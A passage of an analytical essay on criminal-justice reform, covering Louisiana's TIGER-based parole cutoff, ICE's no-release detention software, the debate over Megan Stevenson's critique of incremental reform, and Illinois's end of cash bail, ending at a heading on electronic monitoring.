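TIGER's inputs include a person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Most of these can't change once someone is in prison, and finishing a course or keeping a clean disciplinary record doesn't affect the score. A defendant's score on the Public Safety Assessment can at least fall as the person gets older and missed hearings become less recent.

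These inputs suited the original purpose, since a department deciding who needs the most counseling can reasonably start with people's histories. But a parole board has to judge whether someone has changed since the crime, and a score built almost entirely from earlier facts can't help much with that.

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offenses. In prison he had learned a trade, taken anger management classes, signed up for drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing in September 2024, prison officials told him in writing that he was no longer eligible because his TIGER score put him at moderate risk. Parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and he had once violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew.

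Alonzo Allen had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record, but unlike Alexander, he got a hearing in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addictions, one board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. His success doesn't prove the score wrong, because some people with a moderate rating will do well. But the hearing let the board judge whether Allen was likely to be one of them.

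The law professor Megan Stevenson, who studied Kentucky's bail law, expects the rule to fall hardest on poor and Black prisoners. Work history reflects the jobs available where someone grew up, and drug convictions reflect where police make arrests. Black people already make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, more than double their share of the state's residents. Stevenson bases her prediction on the tool's inputs, and confirming it would require the ratings broken down by race.

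### The 2024 laws

The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists five conditions that a prisoner must meet before the board can grant parole. The prisoner must have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offense, completed 100 hours of pre-release programming where the prison offers it, finished any applicable drug treatment, and completed a literacy, education or job skills program. The fifth condition is a low-risk rating. The vote to release must also be unanimous.

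The law requires a rating from a "validated risk assessment instrument" that the corrections secretary has approved, but it does not name TIGER. The secretary could apparently make parole easier or harder to get by approving a different tool, without another vote in the legislature.

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that unrealistic applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. But the number of cases before the board fell by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023.

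*An Act of Regression* (Sanders, 2024) describes two harsher measures that lawmakers passed in the same session, neither of which involved a score. One abolished discretionary parole for new crimes, which no state had done in nearly a quarter of a century. The other, a strict truth-in-sentencing law, limits how much time prisoners can earn off their sentences.

### How much did the score matter?

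About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings when the law took effect in August 2024, although many would not have been eligible for parole anyway. Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six. By mid-December, the board had canceled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores.

Those 70 cancellations amount to about 16 a month. The board had been granting parole in about half of its hearings, so the canceled ones might have led to eight releases a month, less than a third of the drop. This rough estimate leaves out people who never got a hearing date because of their score, and including them would raise it. But some board members had already been refusing everyone with a moderate or high score, so these prisoners might have won parole less than half the time.

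Later figures point to other causes as well. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the board freed 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from about 48 percent to 26 percent. At the old rate, the 714 hearings would have produced about 340 paroles. So roughly three-quarters of the decline came from holding fewer hearings, and the rest from the board granting parole less often.

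The higher refusal rate is the more surprising result, because prisoners have generally needed a low-risk score to get a hearing since August 2024. Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. Tyrone Charles, 53, had served three decades of a 50-year sentence for armed robbery when he appeared before a three-member panel in July 2025. Steve Prator, a Landry appointee who had been the local police chief when his detectives investigated the robbery, cast the only vote against him, which was enough to keep him in prison. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, explains the overall decline differently. He says the board now hears harder cases because the 2017 laws had already made many nonviolent prisoners eligible for parole.

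Louisiana held 28,093 state prisoners at the end of 2023 and 30,161 two years later. The number had already grown by about 1,700 in the two years before Landry took office. Even if everyone who missed out on parole was still in prison at the end of 2025, the 673 fewer paroles would account for only a third of the growth under Landry, and TIGER would account for only part of that third.

Costs are rising too. WWNO's *Louisiana prison costs surge* (2026) reports that Angola, the state's largest prison, holds 426 more people than in 2024, and Landry wants 688 more beds there. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports that the legislature passed a corrections budget of $816.8 million in June for the 2027 fiscal year. It also cites a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research group, that the prison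 population will double by 2034. The institute attributes this to the cuts in time off for good behavior, which have nothing to do with TIGER.

According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), about 23 percent of its parolees return to custody within five years, and the rate for other released prisoners is nearly twice that. The board's chair writes that this shows the approach works. But the people tracked for five years left prison well before the 2024 law, while the score was still one consideration among many, so the figure is better evidence for the old system. Some gap is also expected, because a parole board tries to choose people who are likely to succeed.

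### The constitutional question

The Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the score requirement may do this to people already in prison, since the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence and prisoners can't improve their scores by behaving well.

No court seems to have ruled on the argument, but the Supreme Court's decision in *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995) suggests how one might. The Court let California hold parole hearings less often for some prisoners because the change was unlikely to lengthen their time in prison. That would be hard to say of a rule that cancels the hearing altogether. Louisiana prisoners generally have no right to appeal a parole denial in state court, so the question may take longer to reach a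 judge.

The closest case is in Tennessee, where two prisoners who lost their bids for parole because of a risk program called Strong-R sued the state's parole board in 2023. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case, *Thomas v. Montgomery*, as ongoing. The prisoners say the program itself is flawed, whereas a prisoner in Louisiana could accept that TIGER predicts well and still object to how the legislature used it.

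### Immigration detention

Louisiana changed only how officials use a score, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the tool itself. In 2017, it removed "release" from the recommendations of software meant to curb detention. Before that, the software could recommend detention without bond, detention with a chance of bond, release, or referral to a supervisor, as The Intercept (2020) explains. Although no answers could lead to a recommendation to release after the change, officers still had to ask each person dozens of questions, which could take half an hour, according to a 2018 complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

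An ICE spokesman said officers could override the software, according to Above the Law's *ICE rigged its vetting tool* (2018), but few seem to have done so in New York. The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender group, sued over detention decisions there in 2020. They alleged that the share of people released had fallen from 47 percent to less than 3 percent, according to LegalReader's *Lawsuit Says ICE Rigged its Own Software* (2020). The groups argued that this share should have risen after 2017, because more of the people ICE was arresting met its criteria for release.

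As in Louisiana, the tool's effect is hard to separate from that of the policy behind it. Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* links the change to a threefold rise in detentions in 2017, to more than 43,000, in a passage about immigrants with little or no criminal history. But an administration that wanted more detention had taken office in January, and ICE didn't change the software until June. ICE officers might have released fewer people even with the old software.

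### What the two cases prove

Critics say both cases prove that a risk score serves the aims of whoever sets the rules for using it. The best evidence is an exception Louisiana made a year later. In 2025 the legislature created a special parole panel for prisoners facing deportation and exempted them from the requirements of a low-risk score and a clean disciplinary record, ProPublica reported. At its first hearings, in August, the panel paroled all nine men who appeared, after a few minutes with each. One had served less than two years of a 13-year sentence for negligent homicide and obstruction of justice. Even a high score would not have disqualified these men, although a moderate one was enough to cancel Alexander's hearing. If legislators had seen the score mainly as a measure of danger, they would have had little reason to drop it for people who might return to the country, a possibility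 that worried one local prosecutor.

Defenders of risk tools can answer that Louisiana didn't need an algorithm to be harsh. It abolished parole for new crimes without one, and Landry's appointees have denied parole to people with low scores. More than two dozen states have paroled fewer people over the past five years, but only Louisiana has used an automatic cutoff. Without TIGER, lawmakers might have barred everyone with a second felony conviction, or everyone convicted of a violent crime, including some people who remain eligible because of a low score.

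Neither account is complete. For people already in prison, abolishing parole outright would have invited the constitutional challenge that Starr describes. A new eligibility condition looks more like a change in procedure and may be easier to defend in court. That may have been part of TIGER's appeal to the legislature, but nothing on record shows that lawmakers reasoned this way, and McMath spoke only of efficiency.

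It is much clearer that these tools are easy to convert. Every prisoner in Louisiana already had a score, so the legislature only had to add a condition to the parole law. ICE only had to edit its software, and the public learned of the change a year later from a Reuters report. New Jersey officials also made their recommendations stricter on gun charges without changing the formula. When a state builds a tool to guide treatment or release, a later government can use it to refuse release with almost no extra work.

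Defenders reply that a law can forbid such uses, for example by barring officials from denying parole on a score alone. That would at least force a public vote before anyone changed the rule. But a legislature can repeal its own limits, and Louisiana repealed most of its 2017 reforms in 2024. Court orders may not be enough either. In the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the lawyers suing ICE say that it kept using the 2017 version of its software after a federal court ruled against it. They asked the court to make the agency restore the earlier version.

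## Do small, tested reforms add up to lasting change?

In 2024 Louisiana repealed most of the reforms it had passed in 2017. The case for gradual reform, made by Greg Berman and Aubrey Fox among others, depends on early gains lasting long enough for later ones to build on them. Repeal can end those gains, but Megan Stevenson, who studied risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia, thinks most reforms produce either no gains or gains that fade without any repeal.

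### Fifty years of trials

Stevenson's *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023) relies on randomized trials. Because chance decides who gets a program, the program is the most likely explanation for a large difference between the groups afterward. Trials are also less affected than other studies by researchers' habit of not reporting disappointing results. In one anonymous survey, 43 percent of quantitative criminologists admitted to not reporting a finding of no effect.

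Her count comes from a 2006 survey by the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh. They looked for every trial of the previous fifty years that had at least 100 participants, appeared in English and measured offending. They found 122, including trials of counseling, job training, boot camps, drug testing, intensive probation and extra policing of high-crime spots. In 29 of them (24 percent), the program had a statistically significant benefit, meaning one larger than chance alone would usually produce. Stevenson does not count how many of the 29 benefits lasted, so the share of programs with a proven lasting effect is probably lower.

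The figure of 29 is less bleak than it looks, though. If none of the programs worked, chance would have produced about three such results. Trials, especially small ones, can also miss a program that works. Stevenson supposes, for the sake of argument, that each trial had only a 40 percent chance of detecting a working program, and points out that if every program worked, about 40 percent of the trials should have shown it. But this shows only that some of them failed. At that detection rate, if 70 of the 122 programs worked, the trials would have detected 28 of them, and chance would have added one or two more. If the trials had an 80 percent chance of detecting a working program, 34 working programs would give roughly the same count. Unpublished failures would lower both estimates.

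### Successes that did not repeat

Stevenson has better evidence from the few promising programs that researchers tested again. In the Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment, random assignment determined whether police arrested a suspect or gave advice and ordered the couple to separate. Arrest led to substantially fewer repeat incidents over six months, and advocates used the result to support mandatory arrest laws around the country. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, then paid for six more trials, and only one found a significant benefit from arrest.

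MacDonald (2024), in *The Precautionary Principle*, disputes Stevenson's account of what followed. Stevenson writes that data from all seven trials showed no consistent or large effect on recidivism. MacDonald replies that the pooled analysis covered five trials, and that arrest reduced new victimization by 25 percent on average, although the effect on recidivism was not statistically significant. Most people would consider a reduction that large worthwhile, so a policy can be useful even when a replication fails.

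Project HOPE, a Hawaii probation program, is a clearer failure. Courts usually let a probationer's violations accumulate until a judge loses patience and imposes months in jail. HOPE's judge responded to every violation immediately with a short stay, such as 24 hours. A trial found large and lasting reductions in drug use and time incarcerated, and at least 160 places adopted the idea. Trials at five other sites then found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation. Some researchers credited the original success to the judge, so another team ran a trial with the same judge on Oahu, with people awaiting trial. Participants failed fewer drug tests and had fewer arrests on new charges, but they spent as many days in jail as the comparison group.

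Multisystemic Therapy, which works with young offenders and their families, did well in four trials, all run by its inventor. A later analysis of 15 trials found an effect close to zero after adjusting for unpublished results. Summer jobs for teenagers are the main exception in Stevenson's review. Several cities' programs reduced arrests or incarceration, and in Chicago violence fell by 43 percent over 16 months. But researchers generally found that the jobs programs led to no later improvement in wages or schooling.

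### Stabilizers and cascades

Stevenson concludes from these results that social and economic forces push people back toward their old path. She calls these forces "stabilizers" and compares them to the sides of a bowl, where an orange pushed up the side rolls back down when released. Many programs depend on a "cascade," in which a small push sets off larger and larger changes.

In theory, a few months of subsidized work after prison lead to a regular job, that job pays for an apartment, and a stable home keeps the person away from drugs and crime. Even if each step works for some people, the effect shrinks with each one. Suppose that out of 100 participants, 30 get a regular job they would not otherwise have found, 15 of those get a home because of it, and the home prevents a new arrest for 5 of those. A drop of five arrests per 100 people is easy to miss in a small trial.

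Researchers tested the theory by offering subsidized jobs to recently released prisoners in Chicago, Detroit, Milwaukee and St. Paul. Over two years, participants were no more likely than the comparison group to hold a regular job, so the expected cascade stopped at its first step. The programs also had no significant effect on the main measures of recidivism. Stevenson argues that whatever made work hard to find before the program, such as unequal access to opportunity, was still there when the subsidy ended. In a national trial of Job Corps, which trains disadvantaged young people, participants' earnings rose for several years, but the gain did not last.

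Stevenson says that her terms restate the pattern in the trials but don't explain it. Reformers can use them to describe an effect that faded, but not to work out whether employers, housing costs or poor training made it fade, or whether a better version of the program would have had a lasting effect.

### What follows for small and large reforms

Stevenson's finding undermines the hope that a series of tested programs will gradually transform people's lives. It is less of a problem for reforms with immediate benefits. She excludes direct effects from her claim, since nobody needs a trial to learn that food relieves hunger. Release from jail is also a direct effect. If a risk score or a text reminder keeps someone out of jail for a week, they gain a week at home, even if the reform changes nothing about their later life.

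Some findings of no effect support less punishment. Stevenson cites studies that use the chance assignment of judges, or cutoffs in sentencing rules, to compare similar defendants with different sentences. Most found that the difference had little effect on reoffending after release, though longer prison terms do prevent any crimes people would have committed during the extra months. Intensive probation also did not reduce crime compared with lighter supervision. When a harsher measure achieves no more than a milder one, that favors the milder one, which is usually cheaper and less harmful.

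Stevenson offers no evidence that large changes would succeed. She says reformers can give people direct help, continue with small programs that probably have small effects, or seek systemic reform. She writes that with systemic reform "we are flying half-blind," because nobody can run a trial of something like prison abolition, which would require the rest of society to change too.

Pyle's invited response, *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World* (2023), extends the image of an orange in a bowl. A hard enough push might send the orange over the side to a new resting place, but nobody knows how high the sides are. Stevenson also compares small programs to a breeze blowing across a strong tide, in which case even a hard push might achieve nothing lasting. The trial results are consistent with both images. Pyle adds that researchers may not have tested the best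 small ideas. For example, removing lead from old houses looks promising but has hardly any trial evidence behind it.

### Do modest gains compound?

In March 2024 the magazine Vital City and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, published responses to Stevenson from more than a dozen scholars, funders and officials. Vital City's *Editors’ Note* reports that many contributors thought evidence-based policy had not gone far enough. Berman co-edits the magazine, so it had a stake in gradualism.

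In Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, the criminologist Aaron Chalfin accepts that most programs do little but asks why anyone should expect a trial to find a transformation. He argues that a 5 or 10 percent improvement is worth having and that several can compound. He cites a study that found that growth in the number of community nonprofits led to a modest fall in violence over several decades. Sherry Glied agrees in Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists*. People have worked on crime for centuries, so she would be surprised if they had overlooked a large and simple remedy. That leaves small improvements, and she writes that "the power of incrementalist policy is in the accumulation of increments."

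Whether small reforms add up depends on how long their effects last. Suppose a state adopts one reform a year for ten years, and each cuts rearrests by 5 percent. If the effects last and don't overlap, rearrests end up 40 percent lower. If each effect fades after a year, rearrests are never more than about 5 percent lower. If the effects last but five of the reforms raise rearrests by 5 percent instead, the ten together cut rearrests by about 1 percent.

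Researchers can't tell these cases apart with an ordinary trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rearrest rate from 40 to 38 percent, they would need roughly 9,300 people in each group. Glied recognizes the problem and points to health insurance, where early studies generally found no effect on deaths but later studies, covering millions of people, found one. Stevenson objects that a trial too small to rule out a slight benefit is also too small to rule out slight harm. She is right, and reformers who adopt ten unproven small changes may be making things better or worse.

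Large-scale trends don't resolve the question either. Chalfin compares New York and Chicago, which had similar murder rates in 1990. Murders fell over a long period in New York, but in Chicago they later returned almost to their peak. He thinks policy may explain part of the difference, but he doubts that research will ever identify a single cause.

### Is sweeping change riskier?

Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig think Stevenson's doubts about small reforms apply even more to big ones. In Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO* (short for "you only live once"), they call radical reform a leap into the unknown. When a small policy fails, officials can change it, but "when YOLO policies fail, they fail spectacularly." One of their examples is high-rise public housing, which the federal government spent billions to build and, decades later, billions to demolish.

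Their best evidence that small steps can last is compulsory schooling. Over the 20th century, most states gradually raised the age at which students could leave school. Each extra year of schooling raised later earnings by 10 to 14 percent and reduced incarceration, with a larger reduction for Black people. These effects are a counterexample to the idea that gains always fade. But the laws applied to every child in a state and kept many of them in class for an extra year, so they were much bigger interventions than most of the programs in Stevenson's review. They suggest that a reform can be adopted gradually and still need to make a large change for each person it reaches.

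MacDonald would put the burden of proof on people who propose systemic change, because it could do great harm. He says Stevenson wants to abandon pilot tests and embrace such change. This overstates her position, since she presents systemic change as one option and says she is not opposed to evidence. Abolitionists can also reply that the United States more than quadrupled its incarceration rate after 1972 without first showing that this was safe, so if untested policies need justification, the present system does too. But this doesn't establish that any particular replacement would be safer.

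In Vital City's *It’s Hard to Change People*, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that many of the failed programs tried to change what people want, which is hard, and that policies that change their circumstances do better. His main examples are more police and more imprisonment, which few critics of the carceral state would welcome. He reports that crime jumped after Italy released a third of its prisoners in 2006. He also thinks summer jobs work mostly by keeping teenagers busy, although some of the trials Stevenson cites found effects after the summer ended. Imprisonment prevents crime outside prison mainly while the person is locked up, so, like a temporary job, it is not a lasting change in Stevenson's sense. Tabarrok compares crime rates without weighing the harm prison does to the people in it.

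### Learning from failure

Several replies argue that a failed replication is useful knowledge. Vital City's *Causal Research* returns to the trials of arrest for domestic violence. Together, the trials helped researchers work out whom arrest protected and whom it endangered, and two of the researchers recommended replacing mandatory arrest laws with guided police discretion. But 176 jurisdictions had adopted some form of arrest policy by 1987, when the later trials had barely begun, and such policies are hard to undo. The essay concludes that reforms should be replicated before they are expanded. HOPE also spread before it was replicated.

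Trials can also end bad programs. Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* credits research with helping to phase out Scared Straight, which took young people into prisons to frighten them and made delinquency more likely. Research showing that very long probation terms don't reduce reoffending helped persuade Minnesota and Texas to cap them. These gains are modest, but they last unless the state reverses them, and they don't require changing anyone's character.

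Reformers can also learn from a program's failures. Becoming a Man, which teaches Chicago teenagers to stop and think in tense situations, cut violent-crime arrests by 45 to 50 percent in two early trials. The gains faded after the program ended, and its effect in later groups was close to zero, perhaps because good counselors were harder to find as the program grew. Cook and Ludwig report that Chicago responded with a version that added mentors and reached young people outside school. Violent-crime arrests among participants fell by 39 percent over two years, and some effect remained after three. This is the kind of progress gradualists promise, but the new program will also have to stay effective as it expands, which its predecessor seems not to have done.

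The economist Jennifer Doleac is the most optimistic about fixing the process. In Vital City's *Fixing the Research-to-Policy Pipeline*, she says Stevenson treats separate problems as one. Registering research plans in advance reduces the number of results that look good by luck or because researchers tried many analyses until one worked. When results hold in only one place, researchers need to run more trials elsewhere. Expanding a program is harder because a program for 100 people might need 10 staff, but one for 100,000 would need 10,000, who would probably be less skilled. Doleac describes a study suggesting that researchers who need 50 staff should recruit 1,000 candidates, rank them and hire 50 at random to see how much quality falls further down the list.

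Doleac has since argued at greater length, in *The Science of Second Chances* (2026), that the justice system should lean toward leniency and give people several chances to recover. *Evidence Over Intuition*, a review in Vital City, says she supports summer jobs, cognitive behavioral therapy and cash for people leaving prison, but also sees promise in electronic monitoring and finds the evidence for violence-interruption programs thin. It notes that even the programs she likes tend to have modest effects. Doleac writes that "most good ideas we try won't work," which is close to Stevenson's finding. They disagree mainly about whether the few successes can add up. Doleac is a senior official at Arnold Ventures, which sponsors the PSA and has funded Vital City and some of Stevenson's research.

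### Direct help

Stevenson suggests that anyone who wants a reliable result "simply give people what they need," such as food, a home or a job. None of the replies described here focuses on defending this idea, though some of their evidence supports it. Cook and Ludwig describe a Mexican program that paid mothers whose children attended school and got preventive health care. A trial found gains in schooling, health care and nutrition, and later studies found that benefits persisted. More than 50 countries copied the program. A similar trial in New York City had less consistent results, perhaps because more children there already went to school and saw a doctor.

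John Maki, who used to run Illinois's public safety grants agency, doubts that direct help is as simple as it sounds. In Vital City's *Why Does Reform Fail?*, he asks what staff should do when, for example, someone in the household is violent. *The Case for Optimism* correctly objects that "recidivism reduction cannot be eaten from a plate," but it also cites a supportive housing program in Denver that reduced arrests. Direct help is easier to justify than a program that relies on a cascade, because an apartment is worth having even if arrests don't fall. Its weakness is that someone has to keep paying the rent.

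### Is recidivism the right measure?

The law professor Erin Collins objects to the standard most of these researchers share. Stevenson cites her article "Abolishing the Evidence-Based Paradigm" (2022) for the argument that evidence-based reform has a political agenda and strengthens the existing system. The usual measure of success, recidivism, illustrates the objection. Courts and prisons justify themselves partly by promising to prevent new crimes, so a researcher who counts only new arrests accepts the system's goal and measures how well a program serves it.

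Suppose a program finds apartments for 100 people leaving prison, and a year later 40 of them have a new arrest, the same share as in a comparison group. The program failed by the usual standard, even though it housed 100 people. Farrington and Welsh included only trials that measured offending, so Stevenson's 24 percent doesn't count any other benefit. Counting only arrests also makes detention look better than release, as Ben Green pointed out about risk scores.

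Reformers can answer that researchers are free to measure more than recidivism. Pyle notes that new data systems link criminal cases to education, family life and lifetime earnings, and *The Case for Optimism* says newer trials cover a wider range of outcomes. The text-reminder trial in Santa Clara County counted how often judges jailed people, and the Utah trial of the PSA counted how often judges released them without bail. A decarceration campaigner could use both numbers without accepting that the purpose of reform is to reduce rearrests.

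This answers the complaint about recidivism but not the broader charge that evidence-based reform protects the system. Stevenson cites the epidemiologist Sharon Schwartz and colleagues, who argue that trials favor changes that leave the system intact, because researchers must hold everything else constant. Stevenson agrees, but she adds that researchers have also used trials to test such changes and found that they rarely have much lasting effect. Collins distrusts trials, but they have produced some of the best evidence against modest programs.

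Deciding who chooses the programs and the outcomes is a harder problem. Pyle points out that many trials need the cooperation of agencies that may prefer the status quo, and those agencies can refuse to test the changes that would threaten them most. In Vital City's *Confronting Radical Uncertainty*, Tracy Palandjian and Jake Segal of the nonprofit Social Finance describe one way to share that power. A small group that oversees a supportive housing program in Anchorage can change the program's contracts, and its members include a community representative with firsthand experience of the issue. A county testing a bail reform could similarly let people who have been in its jail help decide what the trial measures.

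## How have reforms without risk scores fared?

Many advocates also turned against risk tools because of the complaint that reformers leave out the people they mean to help. In 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community groups asked courts not to replace money bail with risk scores. Two years later the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had urged courts to adopt the tools, withdrew its support and admitted that it "did not have the right people at the table" when it designed its program. Both called for reforms that don't need scores. Several states have tried similar reforms, and their results deserve the same scrutiny as the tools.

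### The turn against the tools

The signers of the 2018 statement gave their reasons in The Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. Monique Dixon of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund said that biased policing makes Black and brown people look riskier than white people in the data. David Robinson of Upturn, which studies technology and justice, asked, "risk of what?" He thought records of missed hearings and failed drug tests tempt judges to think they show how likely someone is to flee or hurt another person. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organizer, compared the scores to sentencing guidelines and body cameras, which she said were also promoted as scientific fixes for bias but made it worse. Her argument is close to Naomi Murakawa's.

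The most concrete evidence came from the Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, which had paid bail for more than 3,000 people. New York City's tool at the time rated 88 percent of the fund's clients as a moderate or high risk of flight, yet 95 percent of them came to every court date. At most about 6 percent of the clients with those ratings missed a court date, so the labels were misleading. The tool could still have ranked people well if clients with higher scores missed court more often than the rest.

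The groups wanted fewer arrests, an end to money bail, and detention only as a last resort after a full hearing. On July 31, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which had developed the PSA, replied that it shared several of these goals and still considered risk assessment valuable as part of a larger effort.

The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) explains why the institute changed its mind about these tools. The institute had expected judges to release more people once the data showed how many succeed on release. It came to object that every tool, whatever its "science, brand, or age," depends on data shaped by racism and so deepens inequality. It already opposed using scores to decide on detention, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions of release such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring. That rules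 out Multnomah County's approach, in which scores only set the intensity of monitoring. Sandra Mayson's reply still applies, because judges without a score read the same criminal records.

Many people who run pretrial programs disagreed. In the same month, their professional association, NAPSA (2020), published revised standards that opposed any use of money bail and recommended that courts adopt risk assessments.

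### How abolitionists choose partial reforms

Abolitionists who reject risk scores still have to choose among changes that fall well short of abolition. Most start from Gorz's distinction between reformist and non-reformist reforms, and several have turned it into a checklist. Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022), in *Reforms for Radicals?*, say the aim is to "divest resources, legitimacy, and power" from the criminal legal system. They define a radical reform as one that shrinks the system, points to a different way of organizing society, gives power to the people most affected, repairs past harm, and at least does not worsen those people's material conditions. They expect few reforms to do all five.

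Shehk, Weiss and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of questions for judging bail reforms, which two abolitionist groups published. They ask whether a reform weakens the state's power to jail, monitor or punish people, and whether it challenges the system's size and funding. They also ask whether it protects everyone without sorting people into the deserving and the undeserving, and whether it shrinks the industries and offices that depend on punishment. A risk score does badly on the third question because its purpose is to sort people. Ending money bail could do well or badly, depending on what replaces it. A county could halve its jail population and spend the savings on ankle monitors, which is why Shehk and colleagues warn that "a reform can result in decarceration without getting us closer to abolition."

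Some on the left don't find this useful. *Reforming Abolition*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that looking for non-reformist reforms is a poor way to tell abolitionists from other reformers, since most abolitionists are trying to reform something. The checklists also have a practical weakness, because campaigners usually apply them to a law's text before anyone can observe its effects, and legitimacy is as hard to measure here as in Paul Butler's argument.

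In 2021 Shehk and colleagues answered yes to all four of their questions for Illinois's Pretrial Fairness Act, which had passed that year but not yet taken effect. They were not neutral, since one of them, Sharlyn Grace, had campaigned for the law, and Sarah Staudt, one of its main drafters, gave them feedback. Illinois has since produced enough data to check their answers.

### Illinois after money bail

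Until September 2023, Illinois judges usually set a bond, and defendants had to pay all of it or 10 percent of it to go home. *Abolition in the Real World* (Williams 2025) describes the system that replaced this. Police must ticket people for most minor offenses instead of taking them to jail, with exceptions for safety. Anyone the police do hold sees a judge, who must release them unless the prosecutor petitions for detention. The prosecutor can generally do that only for listed charges, including forcible felonies, sex offenses, domestic battery and serious gun crimes. At a hearing, the prosecutor must then present clear and convincing evidence that the person is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no condition of release would be enough. The decision to detain doesn't depend on a risk score.

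Ray, the invented defendant on monitoring level 2 under New Jersey's framework, is charged with theft. Theft is not on the Illinois list, so he would go home if that charge were the only consideration. But he could still be jailed under the exception for people already on release in another case. A person with no record who is charged with robbery would have low PSA scores but would be eligible for detention in Illinois.

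The law therefore uses the charge for much of what risk scores are used for elsewhere. This protects most people accused of minor crimes, even when a judge is nervous about releasing them. It also gives influence to the officer who chooses the charge, as Lum and colleagues found in their study of inflated bookings in San Francisco.

Jail populations fell at first. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, by Olson, Stemen and colleagues at Loyola University Chicago's Center for Criminal Justice, which has followed the law since it began, reports that average jail populations in the first year fell by 14 percent in Cook County and other urban counties and by 25 percent in rural ones. Nowicki's *Contextualizing cash bail's end* (2022) reports that Loyola researchers had found that the old cash system detained far fewer people than critics and supporters generally assumed, so jail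 populations had less room to fall than many people supposed.

By July 2025, almost two years after the law took effect, the state still had fewer people in jail before trial than before the law, but Cook, Lake and Kane counties had more. The Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice, a campaign group, blames Cook County's new chief prosecutor, Eileen O'Neill Burke, in *State's Attorney Burke Is Increasing Pretrial Jailing*. It cites the Loyola center's conclusion that more frequent requests for detention were the main cause of the county's increase in early 2025.

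Judges granted most of those requests. In spring 2025 the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice (2026) sent volunteers to watch 167 detention hearings in Chicago, and judges agreed to detain in 74 percent of them. The group supports the law and its sample is small. Still, New Jersey judges granted about 62 percent of the 2024 detention motions they ruled on, so detention doesn't look harder to obtain in Illinois in practice. Results also depend on where a person is arrested. WGLT's *Statewide data shows McLean County detains defendants awaiting trial at higher rates* (2026) reports that this central Illinois county jails a larger share of its defendants than is typical.

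Olson and colleagues suggest another cause of the rebound, based on interviews with court officials. The law makes it hard to detain someone at the start of a case but much easier to jail them later for breaking the conditions of release. A missed hearing can bring up to 30 days in jail. A judge can also revoke release after a new charge if both the old and new charges are serious enough, even if neither was on the detention list. Such cases build up over time, which would explain why jail populations fell at first and then rose again. The Loyola team is still checking this against court records.

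From the first half of 2023, before the law, to the first half of 2024, violent and property crime both fell in Cook County and statewide, according to a comparison by David Olson (Capitol Fax, 2024). "We're not saying that the Pretrial Fairness Act reduced crime," Olson said, adding that crime might have fallen further without it. Olson and colleagues' report on detention doesn't include how often released defendants came to court. Kentucky has better evidence on that question.

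### Net-widening

Fewer people in Illinois are in jail before trial, but more are under some form of pretrial control. Olson and colleagues found that the combined number of people in jail and on pretrial supervision rose by 17 percent between July 2023 and July 2025. The number under supervision in rural counties rose by 138 percent.

They attribute most of the rural growth to a new state agency and only a little to the end of money bail. Most Illinois counties used to have no pretrial staff, so their judges could only release people or require a bond. The Office of Statewide Pretrial Services opened in 2021 and began supervising defendants in 2023. Every judge in the state can now order supervision, and the state pays for it.

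A rise in supervision after a reform may be net-widening, meaning that courts now supervise people whom the reform was supposed to leave alone. Suppose a county had 20 people in jail and 10 under supervision before the reform, and 15 in jail and 24 under supervision after it. If all five people who left jail are now supervised, they account for only 5 of the 14 additions. Some of the other nine would have been released with no conditions, and for them the net has widened. Others would have paid a few hundred dollars and gone home unsupervised, so for them supervision has replaced a payment. The number under supervision could also grow because cases take longer to finish.

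The statewide figures can't separate these groups, but they show that supervision didn't simply replace jail, since the total would then have stayed the same. The evidence of net-widening is clearer in New York City, where a supervision program meant as an alternative to money bail also reduced the number of people released without conditions.

A total like this counts a monthly phone call the same as a jail cell, though most people would much rather have the call. The growth in supervision still matters by the abolitionists' own questions, because it adds staff, money and new ways to break a rule. Shehk and colleagues noted in 2021 that the law provided no money for supervision, which its advocates opposed, but expected courts to ask for some. Their favorable answer on the system's size and resources now looks too generous, because another part of the state government built new supervision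 while the law took power away from jails.

Critics often blame risk scores for this kind of growth, because a judge who sees a score of 4 may feel obliged to respond. But once supervision was free and available, Illinois judges used it with little prompting from a score.

### Electronic monitoring

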